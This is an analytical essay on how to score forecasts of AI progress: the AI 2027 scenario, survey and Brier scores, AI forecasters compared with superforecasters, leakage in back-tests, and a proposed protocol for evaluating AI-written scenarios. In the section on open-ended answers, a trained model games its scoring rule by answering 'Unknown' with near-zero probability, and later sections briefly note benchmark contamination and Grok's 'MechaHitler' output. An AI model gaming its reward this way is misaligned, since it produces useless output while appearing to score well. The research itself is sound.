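Authors who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps when the wording is unclear, but they also have an incentive to remember a meaning that fits what happened. The State of AI Report never edits a prediction after publication and prints a reason for every verdict, but it still advises readers to treat its partial hits with suspicion.

The AI Futures Project's verdicts on its unmeasured predictions need the same caution. It found most of them on pace, with comments such as "seems correct" and "fairly accurate". Some were easy, such as a passage about how companies train AI models to follow written rules, which the authors admit was already true when the story came out. The story also predicted that AI systems in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself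 "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behavior that users deliberately prompted, and the authors concluded it was unclear whether this incident counted.

They didn't always grade in their own favor. They reported that the leading American companies were within two months of each other, although the story had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They also lowered their score by revising the estimate of AI's early help with research. Still, a better test would be to give the original text to several graders who had no part in writing it, and publish how often they disagreed. LEAP plans to use a panel partly for this reason, but a panel can judge short, separate claims more reliably than a whole scenario.

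### A survey with numbers and dates

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analyzed the 421 responses with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below gives a simple measure of pace, the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected.

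| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
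| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The mean pace on the five tests is about 1.15, so AI improved slightly faster than these forecasters expected, even though it fell behind *AI 2027* in the same year. This is partly because the *AI 2027* story was faster than its authors' own median forecast. The result also depends on the choice of tests, since AI improved more slowly than forecast on SWE-bench Verified but faster on Cybench.

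The $4.7 billion starting value for revenue was outdated, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion from the correct starting value. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so the outdated value explains only a small part of the error.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. People answered this question with probabilities, so we can use the Brier score.

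| Would the rating rise? | Median probability | Result | Single-term Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to reveal much about the forecasters' skill. The fourth question failed because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April. Including "OpenAI drops the category" as a possible answer could have avoided this.

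These questions produced clear results because each had a number, a date and a source, but we can't use them to judge who is right about the longer term. The half of respondents who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected this later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores lead to automated research. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about its own scenario in February, writing that the evidence at the end of 2026 would probably not settle whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

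### Fifty details and one story

The more claims a scenario makes, the less likely it is that all of them will come true. This *conjunction problem* is severe for a story as detailed as *AI 2027*. With 50 independent details that are each 95% likely, the chance that all of them come true is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

But such a story will get 47 or 48 of its details right on average, so "the scenario did not come true" is a poor summary of its accuracy.

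The details in a real scenario aren't independent, which raises the chance that they all come true. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a fast world in which each of 50 details is 99% likely, and a 40% chance of a slow world in which each is 60% likely. Each detail then has an overall chance of 83%. If the details were independent, all 50 would come true about once in 9,000 times. Because they all depend on the speed of the world, the chance is 36%, which is still less than half the chance of any one detail.

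Readers tend to find a scenario too believable when it is detailed. Tetlock's experts found futures more believable after imagining them in detail, although each detail made the future less likely. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus calls the story "undeniably vivid" and compares some passages to a thriller, quoting one in which the president worries about being betrayed by AI systems. An evaluator can't use such a passage, but it may make the measured predictions around it seem more likely.

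An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by separating the details from the causal claims that connect them. *AI 2027* depends on a short chain of such claims, and some have been much more accurate than others so far.

| Claim | Evidence during 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies keep adding computing power | Mostly on pace in February, though perhaps not for the largest training run |
| AI learns to do longer coding tasks | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace in February, depending on the curve |
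| Better coding AI speeds up AI research | Behind in February, five months ahead in November |
| Faster research leads to superintelligence within about a year | Not yet tested |

The prediction that China would merge its AI projects was wrong, but that miss hardly affects this chain. If the third claim had been wrong, it would have undermined every claim after it, even if most of the small details had come true. A plain count of misses would give both errors the same weight.

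Scenario writers could help by giving each claim a probability conditional on the previous one holding. Probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% for the four claims imply about 22% for the whole chain. An evaluator can then score the claims in order and void the later ones if an earlier one fails. A reader can also reject the last claim without dismissing the rest.

### What one concrete story is for

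Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that *AI 2027* described only one of many possible futures. They write that they accepted this limitation in order to be concrete, because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They also offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. In his introduction, Kokotajlo hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". Shell's planners wanted something close to that, but Kokotajlo and colleagues also name predictive accuracy as their goal, which Shell's planners had given up.

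Their argument has some force. Nobody could have calculated a pace for the UK government's five scenarios, because they contain too few dated numbers. Writing a sequence of events can also expose gaps that a list of separate forecasts would hide, since the writer has to explain how each stage leads to the next. The authors can point to an earlier success, Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Alexander later called a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. But people remember that story because it turned out well, and to judge the method we would also need the forgotten stories from 2021.

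Because the story gives no probabilities, an evaluator still has to guess how confident its authors were in it. In August 2026, two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, supplied some of the missing probabilities. They and Halstead, their co-author on that month's update, each published a median and an 80% interval for when AI will reach full coding automation. They define this as the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. An evaluator can score these forecasts with the weighted interval score, measured here in years.

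| Forecaster | 80% band | Median | Score if it arrives in January 2028 | Score if it arrives in January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 to April 2030 | November 2027 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Halstead | January 2027 to January 2050 | January 2029 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Lifland | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2030 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

A lower score is better, so early arrival of full coding automation would favor Kokotajlo and late arrival would favor Halstead. All three forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI. If the companies do so, that assumption will be false, and an evaluator will have to void the forecasts or estimate when full coding automation would have arrived without the pause or slowdown.

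## AI systems that forecast AI progress

A chatbot can now predict when companies will fully automate coding, giving a date, a range and a few scenarios within a minute. On questions with clear answers, the best AI forecasters do about as well as skilled human forecasters. Researchers have tested them far less on scenario sets, and AI progress is an unusually hard subject for such tests.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

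The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. The institute generates dataset questions from templates and public records, such as share prices and counts of violent events, and takes market questions from prediction platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions. In April, superforecasters still led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

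Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but one of its objections is sound. The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore has to estimate statistically how the two groups compare, and it admits that this estimate grows less reliable over time.

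Another weakness of market questions is that ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they had received and none clearly beat it. A system can therefore do well by copying the price, but a forecaster who writes new scenarios about AI in 2030 has no price to copy.

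Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison, because its bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions during the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

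| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap between the teams was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams are equal, since the 95% confidence interval for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which allows for a lead by either team. The best individual forecasters are still human, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

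Nearly all of these questions have clear answers within months. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 56% of the spring questions were yes-or-no, 31% asked for a number and 13% were multiple-choice. Multiple-choice questions are the closest to a scenario set, and the bots did worst on them, scoring −5.02, but the two teams had only nine multiple-choice questions in common. Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 questions, or about 9%, even though experienced staff run the tournament. Questions based on a page of prose about 2030 would probably have to be annulled more often.

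### Open-ended answers

A few researchers have asked language models for answers that are not on any list. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 questions from news articles and used them to train a small model. A sample question made by the same method asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one name and a probability q that the name is right. It then earns

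1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If the model gives probability q to a name whose true chance of being right is π, its expected score is π² − (q − π)², where higher is better. The model does best by naming the most likely person and reporting an honest probability. The remaining 1 − q works like a residual branch because it covers everyone the model didn't name.

Trained on this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of cases. That answer is safe but useless, much like putting 97% on "none of these". Chandak and colleagues then added a fixed bonus for a correct name, and the share of such answers fell to about 4%. Because the bonus doesn't depend on q, the model still maximized its expected score by reporting its true probability. An evaluator who rewards AI systems for residual probabilities should expect the same kind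 of evasion.

Other language models graded the answers by checking whether the name given referred to the same person as the true answer. Two grading models gave the same verdict about 97% of the time, and manual checks found them right in at least 95% of cases. This is good evidence that a model can match short answers, most of them one to three words long. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

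Asking a model for a story may also make its probabilities worse. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models predicted better when asked directly than when asked to predict through a script. OpenAI's o3, the best model on direct questions, came fifth on scripts, with a median Brier score of 0.199 against 0.184 for the leader. These models are now old, and the test scored only the probabilities, not the stories.

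### Worlds that can run again

A real forecast can be checked against only one outcome, which isn't enough to tell whether a 10% probability was right. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using computer simulations. The researchers pause a simulated world, give 24 language models a written report on its state, and ask them what will happen next. They then restart the world from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster strikes in 20 runs, its true probability is about 2%, and they can compare each forecast with that number.

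They used a city simulator, a strategy game called FreeCiv, and a model of an epidemic. Several of the results bear on scenario sets.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare events in the city | True average 1.5%; the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% |
| Ranges in FreeCiv meant to hold 90% of outcomes | Held 22% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Updating on a revealed fact in FreeCiv | Usually in the right direction, but no model beat a baseline that ignored the fact |
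| Effect of a vaccine in the epidemic | All 23 models scored beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine |

In long-range forecasts, the ranges failed mostly because their upper ends were too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, they did so 56% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases, where outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks ahead. AI progress also involves quantities that can grow quickly, so the upper end of an AI forecaster's range deserves particular suspicion.

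Every model overestimated the probability of rare events, but the questions named each event. People also tend to give too much probability to listed outcomes and too little to unlisted ones. A model could easily overestimate the chance of a named disaster and still underestimate the chance of "none of these".

Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest available reasoning settings, and the written reports left out part of each world's state, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can do. But some other evidence also suggests that AI systems are weaker on conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top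 superforecasters on conditional questions. Most scenarios are chains of conditional forecasts, so parity on ordinary questions doesn't automatically carry over to scenarios.

### When the answer leaks into the test

A quicker way to test a forecaster is a *back-test*, in which evaluators ask it about events that have already happened and try to hide the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways the results leak.

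Forecasters can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it has already been settled. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and that the question has been settled can infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

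Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 brings up its Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured the problem on resolved forecasting questions. Google's date filter let through a page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of 393 questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55% of 389. When a model read pages without leaks, its Brier score was 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, the score was 0.10.

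Leaks of this size can easily lead to a false claim that a system matches human forecasters. In a back-test, the 2025 system AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* considers this the best of the early claims, but notes that the developers acknowledged some leakage and that their live test of 64 markets was too small to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

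Chandak and colleagues used monthly news archives, which don't change after the fact, instead of search engines. They gave the model only articles published at least a month before the answer was due.

Back-testing scenario sets would be harder still. The training data of a model trained in 2026 includes the fact that chatbots became popular in late 2022. If an evaluator asks the model to write scenarios as if it were 2021, it may include that future and give "none of these" a low probability, without any sign that it used hindsight. Testing a model trained before late 2022 would avoid this problem, but would show only how well older models forecast.

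### Checks that need no outcome

An evaluator can find some errors without knowing what happened, by looking for probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that AI will manage month-long software tasks by 2030 and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't. These add up to 110%. Lowering each by five percentage points, to 55% and 45%, would improve the score whatever happens.

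| | 60% and 50% | 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| AI manages the tasks | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| AI does not manage the tasks | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Each figure adds the single-term Brier scores for the two questions. The gain is half the square of the excess, or 0.10²/2 = 0.005. Researchers call measures of this kind *arbitrage metrics* because a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the contradiction. Through training, Chandak and colleagues improved their model by 44% on such metrics, for questions that run as late as 2028. They cite earlier work in which consistency correlated strongly with forecasting accuracy.

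Researchers can also check scenario sets for consistency. The probabilities of all the branches should add up to 1, splitting a branch should leave its total probability unchanged, and the probability of a premise times the probability of a result given that premise should equal the probability of both. Researchers can run thousands of these checks in a day.

But a forecaster can be consistent and still forecast badly. Forecaster A, who gave zero probability to "none of these", would pass every check above, and so would a model that answers every question from the same mistaken theory of AI progress.

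### Why AI progress is a harder subject

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For instance, Alexander says that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the question resolves yes, that forecast will have a single-term Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. One surprise wouldn't show that 5% was unreasonable, and Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a special problem with AI. Still, several features of AI progress make forecasts about it harder to evaluate.

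Companies train on tests until the scores approach 100% or stop meaning much, and evaluators then move on to new ones. In March 2026, a reader of AI Futures Project's blog posted an answer from GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, that gave two examples. OpenAI had said that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated because models had seen solutions during training, and METR had found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the test. When maintainers rather than an automatic grader judged the work, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about 8, a drop of 2.6 doublings caused entirely by the choice of grader.

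Outcomes are also correlated, so a long list of questions may contain very little evidence. Suppose progress will be either fast or slow, with equal chances, and an evaluator asks 20 yes-or-no questions. Each has a 90% chance of a yes in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. The correlation ρ between any two answers is then 0.64, and a standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

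Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.64) ≈ 1.5

Asking 1,000 such questions would raise this only to about 1.6.

Correlation between questions also favors forecasters who gamble. An honest forecaster here answers 50% to everything and has a single-term Brier score of 0.25 whether progress is fast or slow. A gambler who bets on the fast world answers 90% to everything, and can expect a score of 0.09 if progress is fast and 0.73 if it is slow. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster by a wide margin. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes this strategy with a US election in place of AI progress, and recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods. If a leaderboard includes dozens of AI systems, the top one may rank first only because it bet on the world that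 occurred.

If an AI system also grades the forecasts, it may share the forecaster's biases. All 24 models in the city simulation overestimated the chance of rare events, and all 28 models in the measles test set their 75th percentiles too low. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A grader and forecaster from the same company may even have learned what "transformative" or "routine" AI research looks like from much of the same text.

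Developers read forecasts about AI and may act on them, but proofs that a score is proper assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a company might work harder at a goal when a published forecast gives it a higher chance of success, so that its true chance is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast.

| Published forecast | True chance | Expected single-term Brier score |
|---|---|---|
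| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast is accurate, and it gets the worst score. Few forecasts influence the outcome this much, but a company that plans its research with its own AI forecaster could come close. An evaluator can remove this influence by sealing the forecasts until the outcome is known, but then no one else can use them in the meantime.

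### One chatbot estimate, rewritten

The answer that the reader posted also put progress on 15 March 2026 at 70% of the pace in *AI 2027*, "with a rough 60–80% uncertainty band". Nobody can score this estimate, although the answer gave sensible reasons for it, such as rising revenue and better scores on tests of computer use, and described the evidence as mixed.

The chatbot's band is a range of values for the pace, not a range of probabilities. An interval score would suit it if the chatbot had specified how the pace is calculated and how often such bands should contain the truth. The method of calculation matters because the AI Futures Project's own February results ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on how they were averaged, and the band contains only some of those results.

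| Missing part | A version that an evaluator can score |
|---|---|
| Index | A list of quantities published with the forecast; average within each category, then across categories |
| Date | Progress from April 2025 to 31 December 2026, graded in February 2027 |
| Coverage | 80%, with a 10% chance of a result below the band and 10% above |
| Grader | Two people from outside the project, with a third to settle differences of more than 5 points |
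| Failed measurements | Drop a quantity if its source disappears; void the forecast if more than a third disappear |
| Baseline | The AI Futures Project's published 65%, with a band of the same width |

The rewritten forecast might read: "There is an 80% chance that this index will be between 60% and 80%, and our median is 70%." The original was an estimate of the present, so the model should produce new numbers for the later date.

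The chatbot had read the published figure and described its own as a modest upward revision, so comparing its score with the baseline's would show whether the five percentage points it added helped. If the graders arrive at 78%, the chatbot's band scores 20 and the baseline's band of 55 to 75% scores 50, where lower is better. At 58%, the chatbot's band scores 40 and the baseline's scores 20.

In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 70 to 90%. This estimate could be read as support for the chatbot's upward revision, or as evidence against its forecast, since half of the new range lies above the chatbot's band. The question can't be settled without an index and a date.

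### Evaluating an AI that writes scenarios

Suppose that in January 2027 an evaluator asks several AI systems for scenarios of AI at the end of 2028. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have tested separately with others that are still proposals.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Measurable markers | Standard practice in forecasting tournaments |
| A required residual probability | Experiments show that people neglect missing branches; a proposal for AI systems |
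| A rule for mixed outcomes | A proposal |
| A simple baseline | Tested in ForecastBench-Sim and in epidemic forecasting |
| Separate scores for premises and consequences | Researchers have checked premises separately and tested conditional forecasts; scoring both for AI scenarios is a proposal |
| Blind human graders | A proposal for scenarios; people have checked model graders on short answers |

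The evaluator first chooses markers and divides each into levels. The three markers here are invented, and real ones would need a named source and a backup source in case the first disappears.

| Marker at the end of 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | Under 1 week | 1 to 10 weeks | Over 10 weeks |
| Homes, out of 50 chosen at random, where a robot empties the dishwasher unaided | Under 10 | 10 to 40 | Over 40 |
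| Annual spending on AI chips compared with 2026 | Lower | 1 to 3 times | Over 3 times |

Three markers with three levels each make 27 possible combinations, exactly one of which must happen. Each AI system can write any scenarios, but it must state which combinations each scenario covers, and no combination may belong to two scenarios. The remaining combinations form the residual branch, and the system must give that branch a probability.

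A rule written in advance can settle how to score mixed outcomes. Suppose a system writes a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and each of three markers has a level for each scenario. The rule might count a scenario as having occurred if at least two markers are at its level and the third is no more than one level away. The slow and rapid scenarios then cover four combinations each, the moderate one covers seven, and the remaining 12 match no scenario. If AI does superb software work and spending soars, but robots still can't empty a dishwasher, two markers are high and one is low. The rule scores this as "none of these", so no panel has to decide whether it is closer to rapid or moderate progress.

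The simplest baseline treats all 27 combinations as equally likely, so slow has a probability of 4/27, moderate 7/27, rapid 4/27 and the residual 12/27, or 44%. Suppose the AI system assigns them probabilities of 0.20, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.20, respectively.

| Outcome | AI system's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.405 | 0.790 |
| None of these | 0.905 | 0.420 |

By giving the residual only 0.20, the system predicts that the markers will move together, and comparing its score with the baseline's shows whether that prediction helped. The baseline also makes it clear when a system has made its scenarios very narrow. Five scenarios that cover one combination each leave 22 of the 27 combinations uncovered, so the baseline would put 81% on the residual, and a system that also put 81% there would gain nothing over the baseline.

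The evaluator should add a tougher baseline that extends recent trends. In FreeCiv, no model beat a forecast that added the changes seen in other games to the current values. Readers shouldn't rely on an AI system's probabilities if it can't beat a trend line, though its scenarios may still be interesting.

Levels alone can't distinguish a 12-week task from a five-year one, so the evaluator also asks for a median and an 80% band for each marker and scores these with a distance-based rule. To compare systems whose scenarios differ, the evaluator asks each system to divide its probabilities among the 27 combinations.

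A system's forecast might assume that no government halts the training of larger models before 2029. The system has to give that premise its own probability, which the evaluator scores separately. It should also give a second forecast for the case where the premise fails. When given a new fact, the models in FreeCiv usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so an evaluator should look at the size of the difference between the two forecasts.

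Some parts of a scenario, such as a claim that AI has changed how scientists work, won't fit any marker. For these, the evaluator cuts the text into short, dated claims and removes the scenario's title, the probabilities and the name of the system. Human graders receive the claims in random order, mixed with claims from other systems and from people. Each grader marks a claim as true, false or impossible to tell, without seeing the others' answers. The graders should not have made forecasts of their own.

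The evaluator should publish how often the graders agree and how often they would agree by chance. If two graders each randomly mark 90% of claims true and 10% false, they will still agree 82% of the time. A language model could sort the easy claims first, provided people check a random sample of its decisions.

All of this yields one real outcome at the end of 2028, and because the markers are correlated, they amount to only a little more than one test. Simulated worlds could supply many more. An evaluator could pause a game of FreeCiv, ask each AI system for a set of scenarios and the probability that none of them will happen, and then run the game forward 1,000 times from that point. If a system gives "none of these" 10% and 450 of the runs match none of its scenarios, it has underestimated that probability by 35 percentage points. With a few dozen games, the evaluator could learn within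 days whether AI systems neglect missing branches as people do. If a system fails this test in a simple world, there is little reason to trust the probability it gives to "none of these" for AI in 2028. Success in a game may not carry over to real-world forecasts, a question that Lee and colleagues also leave open.
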